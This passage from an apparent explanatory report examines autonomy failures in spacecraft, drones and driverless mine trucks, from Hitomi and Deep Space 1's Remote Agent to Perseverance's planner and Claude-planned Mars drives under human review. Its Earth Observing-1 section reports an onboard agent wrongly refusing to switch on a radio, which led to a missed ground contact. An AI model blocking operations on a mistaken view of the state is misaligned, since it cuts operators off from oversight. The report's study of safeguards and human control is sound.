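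Hitomi's thruster settings were wrong. They had to be updated after the spacecraft extended a long boom in orbit, which changed its mass distribution. An operator at a support company prepared the new values with two engineering tools that had no manual, and did not know that negative numbers from the first tool had to be entered as positive numbers in the second. A colleague should have checked the result in a simulator, but the spoken request was unclear about what needed checking. JAXA did not confirm that anyone had verified the values before ordering their upload on 28 February. No one noticed the error until safe mode used the settings four weeks later.

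Because the signs were wrong, some commands to slow the rotation sped it up instead. JAXA calculated that the boom and the bases of the solar panels would break when Hitomi's rotation reached about 125 to 150 degrees a second. That is more than 20,000 times as fast as it was rotating before safe mode began, and Hitomi broke up within about half an hour.

People had almost six hours to notice the fault and respond. Over the three overseas contacts, Hitomi sent a total of 38 minutes of data, which showed that something was wrong. But since 17 March JAXA had used overseas contacts only to measure the satellite's distance, and nobody monitored its condition during them. The star tracker had already malfunctioned 19 times, and engineers had not finished adjusting it.

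The designers had relied on people to catch this kind of fault. They had considered an automatic alarm for long gaps in the use of star tracker data but left it out because they expected operators on the ground to watch for such gaps. Nobody told the operators this clearly enough, so the fault went unattended even though a person had ample time to deal with it.

### How often software fails this way

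These four missions are a small and selective sample, but failures in which software keeps running and does the wrong thing are common in the historical record. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* examines 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, 31 of them on spacecraft. Most of the others involve aircraft and rockets, and a few involve medical and commercial systems. The list includes DART and Hitomi but not Lewis. For each incident, Prokop and two NASA teams judged whether the software produced wrong output or no output, and whether a reboot would have solved the problem.

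| | Incidents | Reboot would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 47 | 1 |
| No output | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 55 | 4 |

A simple timer can detect and restart a computer that has stopped responding, but it cannot detect errors in one that still responds. A reboot reloads the same program and stored settings, so it rarely removes an error in either. On Lunar Trailblazer, a reboot even restored an error that people had fixed. Resets can also do harm at a critical moment. In 2019, they shut down the engine of the Israeli lander Beresheet during its descent to the Moon.

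Prokop's list contains incidents that caused deaths, losses, delays or close calls and that left a public record. When a reboot fixes a problem in a few minutes, there is often no incident to report, so 4 in 55 is not the success rate of reboots in general.

In 22 of the 55 cases, or 40%, the teams judged that extra code could have prevented the problem. The software ran as written but had no code for the situation that arose. When F-22 fighters first flew across the international date line, in 2007, their computer systems crashed. Testing a program against its written requirements is unlikely to reveal such a gap, because the requirements usually have it too. Prokop therefore recommends reserving some tests for abnormal conditions and unexpected inputs.

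Prokop acknowledges that the counts depend on hindsight and judgement. The survey also assigns each error to a single place, with 58% in the code itself and 16% in stored data. It classes Hitomi as a code error, although the thruster settings that broke the spacecraft apart were data.

### Why identical backups fail together

Spacecraft and aircraft often carry several identical computers, so that if one breaks the others can continue. This works well against hardware faults. Suppose each of three computers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking during a mission, independently of the others, and the craft follows the majority. The system fails only if at least two break, and the chance of that is about 3 × (1/1,000)², or 3 in a million.

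If the mission also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of running into a situation that the software handles wrongly, the chance of failure rises to about 1 in 1,000, and adding more identical computers won't reduce it. All three computers run the same program on the same inputs, so they give the same wrong answer, and comparing them raises no alarm. This is a *common-mode failure*, in which one flaw makes several supposedly separate systems fail together. *Software Common Mode Failure Incidence* (Prokop, 2022) points out that a craft with a single computer is exposed in the same way, since any error in its software affects everything that depends on it.

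Lewis had a backup computer and a second set of thrusters, but the same cut-off rule disabled both sets in turn. Hitomi's safe mode first switched to backup gyroscopes, a backup computer and backup thrusters, but this did not help because the settings for firing the thrusters were wrong. Shared data can have the same effect as shared code. DART's collision avoidance was separate from its guidance, but both used the same estimate of distance.

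Having different people write the backup program helps less than one might expect. Prokop cites an experiment by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson in which several programs were written from the same specification, and two or more failed on the same case much more often than chance would predict. Prokop concludes that a backup needs its own requirements and tests, because a different programming language alone would do little. None of the 55 incidents came from a programming language or an operating system. Under NASA's guidance, the backup should also be simpler than the main software.

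A safeguard can also be independent because it uses a different measurement. After the DART collision, investigators recommended that future spacecraft detect an approaching collision with sensors entirely separate from those used for navigation. JAXA decided that its satellites should use direct measurements, such as the Sun sensor's output or the power from the solar panels, to decide whether to enter safe mode when star tracker data are unavailable. Hitomi's power had already dropped by the first overseas contact, more than four hours before the thrusters fired.

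## Spacecraft that were given goals instead of commands

Ordinary fault protection can only choose among responses that engineers wrote in advance. A team on the ground also plans the spacecraft's routine work in advance, turns the plan into a list of timed commands, and sends the list to the craft. If a fault disrupts the plan, the craft usually cancels the list and waits for help.

Cassini's burn into orbit around Saturn was an exception. Pell, Sawyer and colleagues explain in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent* that if the main engine had shut down, the software would have switched to the spare, calculated how much more the craft had to change its speed, and restarted its list of commands. But engineers had designed that recovery by hand for a single burn. To recover from any broken plan, a craft would have to write its own commands.

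NASA's Ames Research Center and JPL built a program called the Remote Agent to run a spacecraft from goals instead of commands. In October 1995 a prototype steered a simulated spacecraft into orbit around Saturn and made new plans after a wide variety of failures, including some unintended errors in the simulator. NASA then chose the program as one of 12 new technologies to test on Deep Space 1, a probe it launched in October 1998.

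### One goal aboard Deep Space 1

The Remote Agent's instructions for its flight test were very short. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, list only two goals: spend an hour a day determining the probe's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Neither goal specified how to achieve it. The orbit goal passed through three programs:

1. The *planner* worked from a model of the spacecraft, a set of general statements about what each part does and needs. According to the model, determining the orbit required pictures of certain asteroids. The planner got a choice of asteroids from the navigation software and scheduled a task to photograph them. The model also required the camera to point at an asteroid for as long as the photography lasted, so if the probe was facing another way, the planner scheduled a turn.
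2. The *executive* carried out the plan. It started the photography only after the turn had finished and the probe was holding its direction. It then broke the task down into single commands to the camera and kept checking that the camera was on.
3. The *diagnosis program*, called Livingstone, tracked every command and compared the sensor readings with the model. If they disagreed, it looked for a combination of working and failed parts that would explain all the readings, and suggested a repair to the executive.

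This method can diagnose a fault that no sensor measures directly. In one test, the diagnosis program had to tell a failed sensor from a failed device. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* compares this to working out whether a car's engine or its warning light is faulty.

If no repair worked, the executive abandoned the plan, put the probe into a safe state and requested a new plan. This was much like ordinary fault protection, except that the probe resumed work once the new plan was ready, without waiting for Earth.

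### The flight test and the deadlock

A program that writes its own commands can get into far more situations than anyone can test. In *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report that they could run only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic testbeds. So they ran most of their tests on simpler simulators, where they found more than 800 bugs in six months, and used the realistic testbeds mainly for scenarios in which nothing went wrong.

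The team prepared four scenarios and flew two of them:

| Scenario | Content | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | Carry out a plan made on the ground, without the ion engine | Not flown |
| 6 days | Plan on board, with about four days of engine use and several simulated faults | Replaced in March 1999 |
| 2 days | A compressed version with about 12 hours of engine use | Began 17 May 1999; stopped with about 70% of objectives met |
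| 6 hours | The remaining objectives | Flown 21 May 1999; total reached 100% |

The six-day version was dropped because the Deep Space 1 project did not want the camera turned off and needed the probe to stay on course for an asteroid. Then, on 6 May, an unrelated fault put the probe into safe mode. The recovery took about a week, and the project skipped the 12-hour warm-up to leave time for the two-day test.

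The planner's first search took a different path from the one the team had seen on the ground, because the probe's file of asteroid goals differed from the testbed's and made the problem slightly different. The planner still produced a correct plan. Later, when a simulated fault left the camera switch stuck on, it produced a new plan that kept the camera on.

At about 7 a.m. on 18 May, about 20 hours into the test, the team noticed that the Remote Agent had not commanded the ion engine to stop as planned. The executive was stuck, but the rest of the software and the probe were healthy. Operators used low-level commands to collect information and then ended the experiment. Ending it was easy by design, because a single command from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection could disable the Remote Agent completely.

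The executive had stopped because of a *deadlock*. Two of its threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues explain in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* how an error of the same form arises. A thread checks whether anything has changed, finds that nothing has, and goes to sleep until a signal wakes it. If the change comes after the check but just before the thread is asleep, the thread misses the signal and stays asleep. The remedy is to make the check and the start of the sleep a single step that nothing can interrupt, but the programmers had not done this.

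The error depended on very precise timing, and it had not appeared in thousands of runs of the same code on the ground or in more than 300 hours of testing the whole system. If that timing had a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each run, the chance of missing it in 3,000 runs would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Repeated testing can rule out common timing errors but is a poor way to find rare ones.

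A better method was already available in 1997, when Havelund and colleagues analysed part of the executive with a model checker. This tool works through every possible order of events in a simplified copy of a program. They found five errors. One had the same form as the later deadlock but was in another part of the code. Each check took 20 seconds or less, but writing the simplified copy took about 12 person-weeks. After the flight, a team that had no contact with the people debugging the Remote Agent found the deadlock with a similar tool.

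The Remote Agent team found the cause by late afternoon on the day of the failure and wrote a patch, then designed and tested the six-hour scenario overnight. Managers accepted the scenario but refused the patch because nobody had tested it enough. They judged that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours, and the team prepared a fallback procedure in case it did.

Flying with a known error was consistent with the team's caution about late changes before the flight. Its review board had rejected 18 of 66 proposed software changes, including six of the last ten, because each would have altered a program that had already been tested. Six years later, a late change that engineers had not tested properly contributed to DART's collision.

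In the second run, other software on the probe failed to confirm a step in starting the engine, and the Remote Agent correctly stopped the start-up. Its record of the probe's condition became inaccurate, but this did no harm, and the run met the remaining objectives. According to JPL, the Remote Agent responded correctly to all four simulated faults across the two runs.

The Remote Agent's 100% score means that it demonstrated every ability on a list, such as making a new plan after a failure, but the score does not measure reliability. By Frost's count, the program controlled the probe for a total of 29 hours, while its developers watched around the clock.

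### Layers of checks on Earth Observing-1

The Autonomous Sciencecraft, software that NASA put on its Earth Observing-1 satellite, ran for much longer. The satellite launched in 2000, and the software began work in 2003. A satellite in a low orbit typically has eight chances a day to contact the ground, so it spends about three hours at a time without supervision.

The software searched the satellite's images for events such as eruptions and floods and could schedule more pictures without human approval. In 2004 it detected unusual heat from an eruption at Mount Erebus, a volcano in Antarctica, and scheduled another observation by itself.

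Tran, Chien and colleagues describe three layers of software in *Safe Agents in Space*. The planner worked on a scale of tens of minutes and continually repaired its schedule as conditions changed. The executive worked on a scale of seconds. It turned each activity into commands, checked the satellite's condition before sending each command, and checked afterwards that it had worked. The satellite's ordinary flight software received the commands and could reject dangerous ones, whether they came from the agent or from people.

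Specialists in each part of the satellite listed the ways the agent could damage it. For each hazard, the developers added every safeguard they could build with reasonable effort, often one in each layer and another in the ground team's procedures. Two examples show how this worked:

| | Instrument overheats because it stays on too long | Instrument faces the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Ground team | Checks that a switch-off command follows each switch-on command in time | Checks the satellite's direction whenever the covers are open |
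| Planner | Schedules the two commands within the time limit | Schedules turns only when the covers are closed |
| Executive | Switches the instrument off if it has been on too long | Blocks turns while the covers are open |
| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down | Puts the satellite into safe mode |

One of the cameras had a 19-minute limit on how long it could stay on. If the planner left it on longer by mistake, the executive or the flight software could still turn it off. But the checks were only partly independent, because the developers generated some of them automatically, and checks generated from the same description would all repeat any mistake in it.

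The developers also planned to increase the agent's autonomy in phases, so they could measure how well it performed before each increase. A separate program connected the agent to the flight software. On command, this program could block everything the agent sent or shut down part or all of the agent.

### When the agent was wrong about the satellite

Tran and colleagues found that errors in the agent's model of the satellite were the most common cause of trouble. The project had no realistic testbed, and the simulators it used instead made several wrong assumptions. The paper describes four incidents in detail:

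- **1 April 2004.** A bug in the flight software's clock code made the executive conclude that an image-processing step had failed, although it had succeeded. Two analyses depended on that step. It was too late for the planner to cancel the first, but the executive's own check blocked it. The planner removed the other, which was due an hour later.
- **15 July 2004.** The executive refused to turn on a radio because its voltage and current were not at the required level. They could only reach that level once the radio was on. The simulator had kept both values permanently at the "on" level, so testing had not revealed the mistake. Operators sent the stored images to the ground by hand. Meanwhile, the agent had also refused to erase the images because it had no confirmation that they had been sent.
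- **31 January 2005.** Operators made an unscheduled contact and turned the radio on themselves. The planner's model allowed the radio to be turned on only if it was off, so the planner deleted the next scheduled contact. The operators later turned the radio off again, but by then it was too close to the contact to put it back in the schedule.
- **26 February 2005.** The processor was so busy that the executive did not register that an instrument cover had closed. It sent the command to close the cover again, which did no harm.

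In each case the agent had incorrect information about the satellite's state, which led to lost work or an unnecessary command. On Hitomi, the same kind of error led the software to fire thrusters, and the satellite broke up. The Sciencecraft's checks mostly stopped it from acting when something seemed wrong, and a satellite in a stable orbit can usually sit idle for a few hours without harm.

Refusing to act was more harmful when it affected the radio. In January 2005, the agent's mistake made the ground team miss a scheduled contact with the satellite. This mattered little because there were eight possible contacts a day. Some deep-space missions have contact only once a week or less, so the same mistake there could leave other faults unattended for much longer.

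To resolve each radio incident, the developers removed the constraint that had caused the refusal. They judged that removing the constraint behind the January incident posed no risk to the satellite. The developers chose which four incidents to report, so the incidents illustrate how the agent failed but not how often.

### From half an hour to a full day on Mars

The Perseverance rover's onboard planner is the best-documented example of autonomy introduced in phases. For more than two years after the landing, operators fixed the time of each activity in advance. They allowed extra time and energy in case an activity ran long, so the rover was often idle. The planner can adjust the schedule itself when an activity fails or finishes early or late. Its job is narrower than the Remote Agent's was, because people still choose the activities and limit when each may happen.

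Development began in 2016. In *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (2025), Waldram describes the approach as "crawl, walk, run":

1. In the first trial on Mars, the planner controlled the rover for about half an hour, with dummy activities that moved none of its machinery. A second trial added radio contacts and periods of sleep. In a third, the planner ran a full Martian day of real work.
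2. Regular use began on 5 October 2023. At first the planner could change when activities started and how long they lasted, but not their order.
3. Later, operators let it reorder activities, extend drives and add optional observations if there was energy to spare.

More than 150 staff took the training beforehand. The mission team never turned on some of the planner's features because their benefits would not have justified the work of testing and supporting them.

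By 25 September 2025 the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 Martian days, according to Chien's *Trusted AI on Mars* (2025). No anomaly had forced the mission back to the old method. Waldram counts 25 anomaly reports connected with the new system up to early 2025, out of 159 for the whole mission. Far more of these problems were found on the ground than on the rover. The planner has raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026).

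### Mars drives planned by a language model

In December 2025, Perseverance drove two routes planned by Anthropic's language model Claude, which ran on Earth. The rover covered 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026).

Human planners normally study images of the terrain and mark a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, for the rover to follow. For these drives, Claude analysed orbital images and data on the slope of the ground, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the model built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

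Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a simulated copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL describes the route as planned without human route planners, but people reviewed it and, according to Anthropic, made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, for example, images from the rover's cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, so the drivers divided the route there more finely than Claude had.

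The language model worked under supervision. It produced a plan on Earth, where people had time to find and correct mistakes before the rover moved. Nobody could step in during the drive, but by then the rover was using its conventional navigation software, which steers around obstacles between waypoints. That software has driven the rover for most of its journey, according to *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026).

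The engineers estimated that using Claude this way would halve the time needed to plan a route. Two successful drives are too few to show how often the model would make a dangerous mistake or how often the checks would catch one. In August 2026, NASA was still testing an AI tool for preparing routes, according to *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026).

Other researchers give language models a smaller role. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a conventional planner to choose the route and a language model to explain the result to people who do not know how the planner works.

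### Why missions were slow to adopt it

More than 24 years passed between the Remote Agent's flight and the regular use of Perseverance's planner. Frost, who worked at NASA Ames, wrote in 2011 that people in the field had expected this kind of autonomy to spread quickly after Deep Space 1. The Autonomous Sciencecraft did go from a demonstration to everyday use, but few missions followed.

One reason was that the costs were easier to see than the benefits. A mission has to pay for extra software and testing before launch, while any savings in staff time come later and are hard to estimate. Perseverance's team had evidence of the waste they wanted to reduce, because data from the older rover Curiosity showed how long it had sat idle. Saving energy will also matter more as Perseverance's nuclear power source weakens.

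Managers also wanted to know whether an autonomous system would prevent more losses than its own errors would cause. A typical space mission costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and replacing a lost one can take years. The trials could not settle the question, and even Perseverance's long record leaves much doubt. A planner with a 1 in 219 chance of destroying the rover on any given day would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 656 days without a loss. At that rate, a rover would last a little over seven months on average. Nobody thinks the planner is that dangerous, but confidence in it rests mainly on its design, its tests and the fault protection underneath it.

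The early record was also mixed. Frost overlooked DART's collision when writing that autonomous systems had succeeded whenever missions used them.

Operators had practical objections too. The Remote Agent's developers first aimed to automate as much as possible, but when they began working with a ground team, they had to add ways for people to give detailed commands, correct the agent's information and follow its work closely. Pell and colleagues concluded that operators needed to be able to choose how much autonomy to use. Frost warned that autonomy that works only for short periods may be worse than none, because people who step in must first work out what state the craft is in and how it got there.

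Experience could have answered some of these doubts, but missions had few chances to gain it. Deep Space 1 and Earth Observing-1 both belonged to NASA's New Millennium Program, which existed to test new technology in flight. By the time Frost wrote, NASA had no long-term strategy for continuing that work on autonomy. Perseverance's team tested the rover's planner during a mission that was already running well. They made test cases from command lists the rover had already carried out, and they could return to the old method if the new one failed.

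## What drones and trucks do when contact is lost

Perseverance's operators know in advance when they will be out of contact with the rover. Drones and haul trucks are normally in constant contact, so a dropped connection means something has gone wrong. The onboard software can detect that signals have stopped arriving, but not determine the cause. The receiver may have broken, a transmitter may have failed, a hill may be in the way, or the operator may have stopped sending.

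Designers therefore choose one response in advance for all these causes. A spacecraft tries its spare radio equipment, a drone flies a preset route, and a mine truck stops where it is. All three responses depend on assumptions about the machine and its surroundings, and accidents have happened when those assumptions were false.

### A spacecraft's command-loss timer

Long silences are normal for a spacecraft, so its software needs a way to tell when one has lasted too long. It usually uses a *command-loss timer*, a countdown that restarts whenever a valid command arrives. If the timer reaches zero, the software treats the craft's own radio as faulty. It points an antenna at Earth and tries the spare receivers and antennas in turn, waiting on each long enough for a command to arrive.

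The length of the countdown depends on how often people make contact. If they send commands every three days, a four-day timer runs out after one missed contact, while a seven-day timer runs out only after two in a row. A longer timer causes fewer false alarms, but the craft takes longer to react when its radio has failed.

The response is designed for cases where people are still trying to send commands. In April 1978, while Voyager 2 was on its way to Jupiter, controllers neglected to send it any command for a week. The timer ran out, and the software switched from a working receiver to the spare. The spare turned out to have a fault that limited it to a very narrow range of frequencies. When the craft switched back, the main receiver worked for about half an hour and then failed for good. Controllers have had to use the damaged spare ever since.

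The timer also works only if the craft can survive until time runs out. A craft coasting between planets usually can, but Lunar Trailblazer's battery ran down about a day after launch.

### A drone's lost-link route

A drone that loses contact has to respond within seconds or minutes, and most large drones cannot stop in the air. In a typical lost-link routine, the aircraft climbs to improve the chance of restoring radio contact, then circles somewhere safe. If contact does not return, some drones fly home and land. On small drones, operators choose the response in a menu. The manufacturer Skydio lets them set before take-off whether the aircraft will return or hover, how long it will wait, and whether it will land afterwards.

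In April 2006 a Predator B, a larger successor to the Predator, crashed near Nogales, Arizona. US Customs and Border Protection was using it to watch the Mexican border. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, set out the aircraft's lost-link routine in detail. According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the routine normally had three stages:

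1. The aircraft turned to a preset heading and climbed at full power for 51 seconds. It skipped this stage if it was already near or above a preset altitude.
2. It flew to a point 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 km) away at the preset altitude.
3. When it got there, or after 30 minutes at most, it followed a series of preset points and altitudes until someone restored the link.

The aircraft could not land without a link. If nobody restored contact, it would run out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route. A smaller Predator crashed in Southwest Asia in January 2005, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Loss of control caused Predator crash* (2005). Its crew lost contact and restarted both control stations but never regained the link, and the aircraft eventually ran out of fuel.

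Circling gives people time to repair the link, and a Predator B can stay up for more than 30 hours. But the routine works only if the aircraft can still fly, the route avoids people on the ground, and air traffic controllers know where the aircraft will go. At Nogales the aircraft could not stay in the air, and the route and the coordination with controllers were poorly planned. A contractor had picked the route's points from a satellite image website, where some of the pictures were up to three years old. Neither the contractor nor the border agency checked in any other way that the points avoided populated areas.

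### The crash near Nogales

The pilot sat at one of two nearly identical consoles at an Army airfield in Arizona. A Border Patrol agent normally operated the camera from the other. On the camera operator's console, one lever set the camera's iris, and its middle position locked the setting, but on the pilot's console the same position shut off the engine's fuel.

At about 3:30 a.m. the pilot's console froze, and the pilot decided to fly from the other one. The checklist required matching the levers on the two consoles first, but the pilot, who had 27 hours of experience on the Predator B, was in a hurry and did not use the checklist. The lever on the second console was in its usual middle position.

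| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console, and the engine loses its fuel |
| 03:33:01 | An engine failure warning appears on a screen |
| 03:33:15 | The camera picture disappears |
| 03:35:03 | All data from the aircraft stop |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits a hillside |

An alarm also sounded, but the system used the same tone for every warning, and a technician in the room took it for the loss of a satellite link. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The technician thought the second console had frozen too. They decided to start the lost-link routine, so the technician switched off the ground transmitter.

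The routine was to fly a route that needed engine power. No fuel was reaching the engine, so the aircraft glided down until hills blocked the radio signal. Soon after the technician switched off the transmitter, an instructor came in and saw that the levers on the console were in the wrong positions, but by then nobody could contact the aircraft.

For about two minutes before the crew switched off the transmitter, moving one lever might have allowed the engine to restart. Once they cut the link, nobody could correct the fault, and the aircraft flew on unattended for about 15 minutes.

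The fuel cut-off was a common-mode failure, because closing one valve stopped the engine and also disabled the backups. Without the engine's generator, the aircraft turned off equipment to save its battery, including a satellite radio that offered limited control from beyond the horizon. The automatic engine restart worked only if that radio was on, so it was lost too.

Air traffic controllers expected the aircraft to follow the course it had flown when it lost its link before, at 15,000 feet through a corridor north of Nogales. The flight's permit required the pilot to tell them which route was loaded, but the pilot had not done so and could not tell them where the aircraft was. The controllers closed the airspace below 15,000 feet. Even with a working engine, the aircraft would not have done what they expected, because the pilot who set up the flight had entered an initial lost-link altitude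 of 9,000 feet.

The crash injured nobody. The border agency required an instructor to be in the room while this pilot flew, but none was there. The NTSB attributed the crash to the instructor's absence and the skipped checklist, and also blamed poor maintenance and supervision. The control station's log showed 16 earlier freezes in under five months, and technicians had not found the cause.

### When the drone does not follow its route

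In other cases the aircraft was in working order but did not carry out the routine. On 2 August 2010 a Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter weighing about 1.4 tonnes, lost its link 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. Flight Daily News (2010) reported that it was programmed to return to base but veered northwest, away from it.

The Navy's programme manager, Captain Tim Dunigan, gave a fuller account in a statement included in Grams luftfartsblogg's *UAV on the loose due to lost link* (2010). The helicopter flew 23 miles (37 km) at about 1,700 feet and entered the restricted airspace around Washington, about 40 miles from the city. After about 20 minutes without contact, the operators switched to another control station, restored the link and landed the helicopter safely. No other aircraft had to change course.

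Dunigan attributed the failure to a "software anomaly". The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), apparently drawing on Aviation Week, reports that a command seems to have reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine, causing the software to abandon the routine. If so, the error resembled the one that stopped the Remote Agent on Deep Space 1, where a signal that arrived at the wrong moment left the program stuck. Fire Scouts had flown more than 1,000 hours since December 2006 before the fault appeared.

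A radio link rarely fails all at once. It can fade, return for a second and fade again, so a lost-link routine has to handle commands that arrive while it is starting or running. A test that only switches the transmitter off would not show whether the routine can handle such commands.

The danger from the Fire Scout was limited because its transponder, which identifies an aircraft to radar, signalled to air traffic controllers that it had lost contact, and because the operators had a second station that worked. An Army Shadow drone lost its link shortly after take-off and should have returned automatically, but it flew from Arizona to Colorado over more than five hours, Flying magazine reported. Ten days later a camper found it in a tree, 632 miles from where it had started. In Afghanistan, according to The Register, an American fighter shot down a Reaper, the Air Force's version of the Predator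 B, because the drone had stopped responding and was heading for the border.

### A command to crash

A test aircraft often carries a *flight termination system*, which makes it crash on command before it can leave the range, so test ranges do not rely on a fighter to stop a runaway drone. The system has to work when everything else has failed, so it has its own receiver and can be triggered even if the aircraft's main software has not detected a problem.

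On 29 March 1999, such a system destroyed a working Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone worth $45 million. The drone crashed about 20 minutes into a flight from Edwards Air Force Base in California (Baker 1999, *Global Hawk UAV crashes at Edwards*). It was at 41,000 feet when it received the termination command. It shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral dive, according to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*. Nobody on the ground was hurt.

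The self-destruct command came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, more than 250 km away. Flight International, citing the Air Force's findings, reported that staff there were testing a transmitter for Global Hawk flights planned for the following month, so the receiver on board recognised the signal. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999) records that the aircraft received the commands to arm its self-destruct system and to destroy itself from a range that was not involved in the flight.

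The termination system had a safeguard against stray commands. Norris, who interviewed the manufacturer's programme manager, describes three radio tones. If the first tone stopped, the aircraft returned to land. The second armed the termination system, and the third kept the armed system from acting. By the manufacturer's account, the aircraft was banking when the stray command arrived, and the bank briefly interrupted the third tone.

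The Air Force said the aircraft flew so high that it lost the signal from Edwards and picked up the next strongest, from Nellis (AP, 1999). But Flight International reported that no termination transmitter at Edwards was operating during the flight. Both accounts say the command that brought the aircraft down came from Nellis, but they leave it unclear which signal should have protected it. In either case, the safeguard depended on uninterrupted contact, so it was least reliable when contact was poor.

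Edwards and Nellis did not coordinate their frequencies because the rules required it only within one training area. That rule suits low-flying aircraft. Over flat ground, an aircraft can receive a ground transmitter up to roughly 4.1√h kilometres away, where h is the aircraft's height in metres. At 41,000 feet (12,500 metres), this is about 460 km. A transmitter 250 km away comes into range at about 3,700 metres, so the Global Hawk was in range of Nellis long before it reached its altitude at the time of the crash.

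The Air Force changed its termination procedure for the Global Hawk. Tow (2011) opened *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, a presentation on a later, encrypted system, with video of the crash. Encryption lets a receiver reject commands that do not come from its own range. Changing transmitters during a flight is also risky. In November 2001, an Army missile that was flying normally destroyed itself while its operators were transferring the termination receiver from a ground transmitter in Alaska to one on an aircraft, according to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001).

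A termination system also has no information about what is below the aircraft. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch describes a test flight in which an experimental drone stopped responding and left its permitted area because of a navigation fault. The operators ended the flight only after confirming that the drone was over a place where it could fall safely.

### Why a truck's stop is not always safe

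A driverless haul truck gets the locations of other vehicles, and the stretch of road the haulage system has reserved for it, over the mine's wireless network. If it loses the network, it can't check whether the road ahead is free, so it stops immediately. It can do this without diagnosing the fault or planning a route, and a stationary truck is usually much safer than a moving one.

The rule assumes that the truck can stop within its lane. Pascoe and colleagues studied four years of incidents at Jimblebar, an iron ore mine in Western Australia that BHP was converting to driverless trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023), in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, quote the study's finding that loss of the network stopped trucks at once and "frequently caused lane breaches". The safety response therefore put trucks in road space that the system might have assigned to another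 vehicle.

The truck's rule for lost contact takes no account of the road surface, whereas an experienced driver who lost radio contact on a wet ramp would probably slow down gently. Braking distance grows with the square of speed and shrinks with grip. A truck travelling at 40 km/h that slows by 3 metres per second every second stops in about 21 metres. On a wet road with half the grip, it needs about 41 metres, and it may slide sideways if its wheels lock.

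A hard stop on a wet road can end in a slide, as an incident in February 2016 shows, although the regulator's summary does not mention a network failure. A truck slid on a freshly watered road, left its lane, corrected itself and stayed in the lane for about 45 metres. When it began to leave the lane again, the system ordered a stop. The truck braked heavily, slid about 20 metres and came to rest about 4 metres outside its lane.

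One network failure can also stop several trucks at once, wherever they are, and someone may then have to drive out to recover them. In October 2018, driverless trucks at a Western Australian mine were passing another that had stopped on a ramp, leaving a single lane. A worker got into the stopped truck and drove it manually into the path of a passing truck, and the two collided. The equipment that broadcast the recovered truck's position was not yet fully working, so the other truck received no warning. Haight and Burgess-Limerick note that every component had worked as intended.

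Stopping is not an obvious choice for a drone on a runway either. The US Air Force Special Operations Command (AFSOC) reported on an MQ-9 (the military Predator B) that lost its link during take-off. Its software continued the take-off without a pilot because the aircraft was moving faster than 50 knots and no longer detected a signal from the ground. But the aircraft had been turning left at the time, and nobody could correct the turn. It ran off the runway, hit a sign and burned. Even if the software had been designed to brake instead, the aircraft would still have needed steering.

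### When contact comes back

A truck that stops because it has lost contact may resume its unfinished task when contact returns, even though people and vehicles have moved in the meantime.

On 11 February 2019 a driverless truck was reversing at Fortescue Metals Group's Christmas Creek mine in Western Australia when it lost its wireless connection and stopped. According to a press account that Haight and Burgess-Limerick cite, the connection returned and the truck's laser scanner detected another truck parked behind it. The truck stayed where it was at first, but then reversed into the parked truck.

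Fortescue's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, said that the collision "was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system" and that no one had been at risk, according to HR Career's *Fortescue calms autonomous concern*. Her statement does not explain why the truck moved after detecting the obstacle. Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that there was clearly some error involving communication between the truck and the control room. They add that the outcome could have been very different if an occupied light vehicle had been behind the truck.

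A similar case in Queensland happened closer to people. After a communications failure, an excavator operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. The operator was on the way back when the connection returned, and a driverless truck already in position for loading reversed towards the excavator. Australia's Mining Monthly reported that the operator could not move the excavator's arm out of the way in time. The truck damaged the arm but hurt nobody.

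The most dangerous of these incidents happened on 29 December 2019 at an open-pit mine in Western Australia, where two trucks moved off as workers were boarding them. The state's mining regulator, the Department of Mines, Industry Regulation and Safety (DMIRS), published its findings 17 months later. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) gives this sequence:

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and several vehicles lost contact with the haulage system.
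2. Two driverless trucks nearby stopped. Staff believed that they had lost contact too and could not start again by themselves.
3. Two operators went out to recover the trucks manually.
4. Because staff thought the trucks could not move, they gave instructions to deactivate the other vehicles in the area, which removed those vehicles from the haulage system.
5. The operators had reached the trucks and were about to board when someone deactivated the last vehicle that had lost contact.
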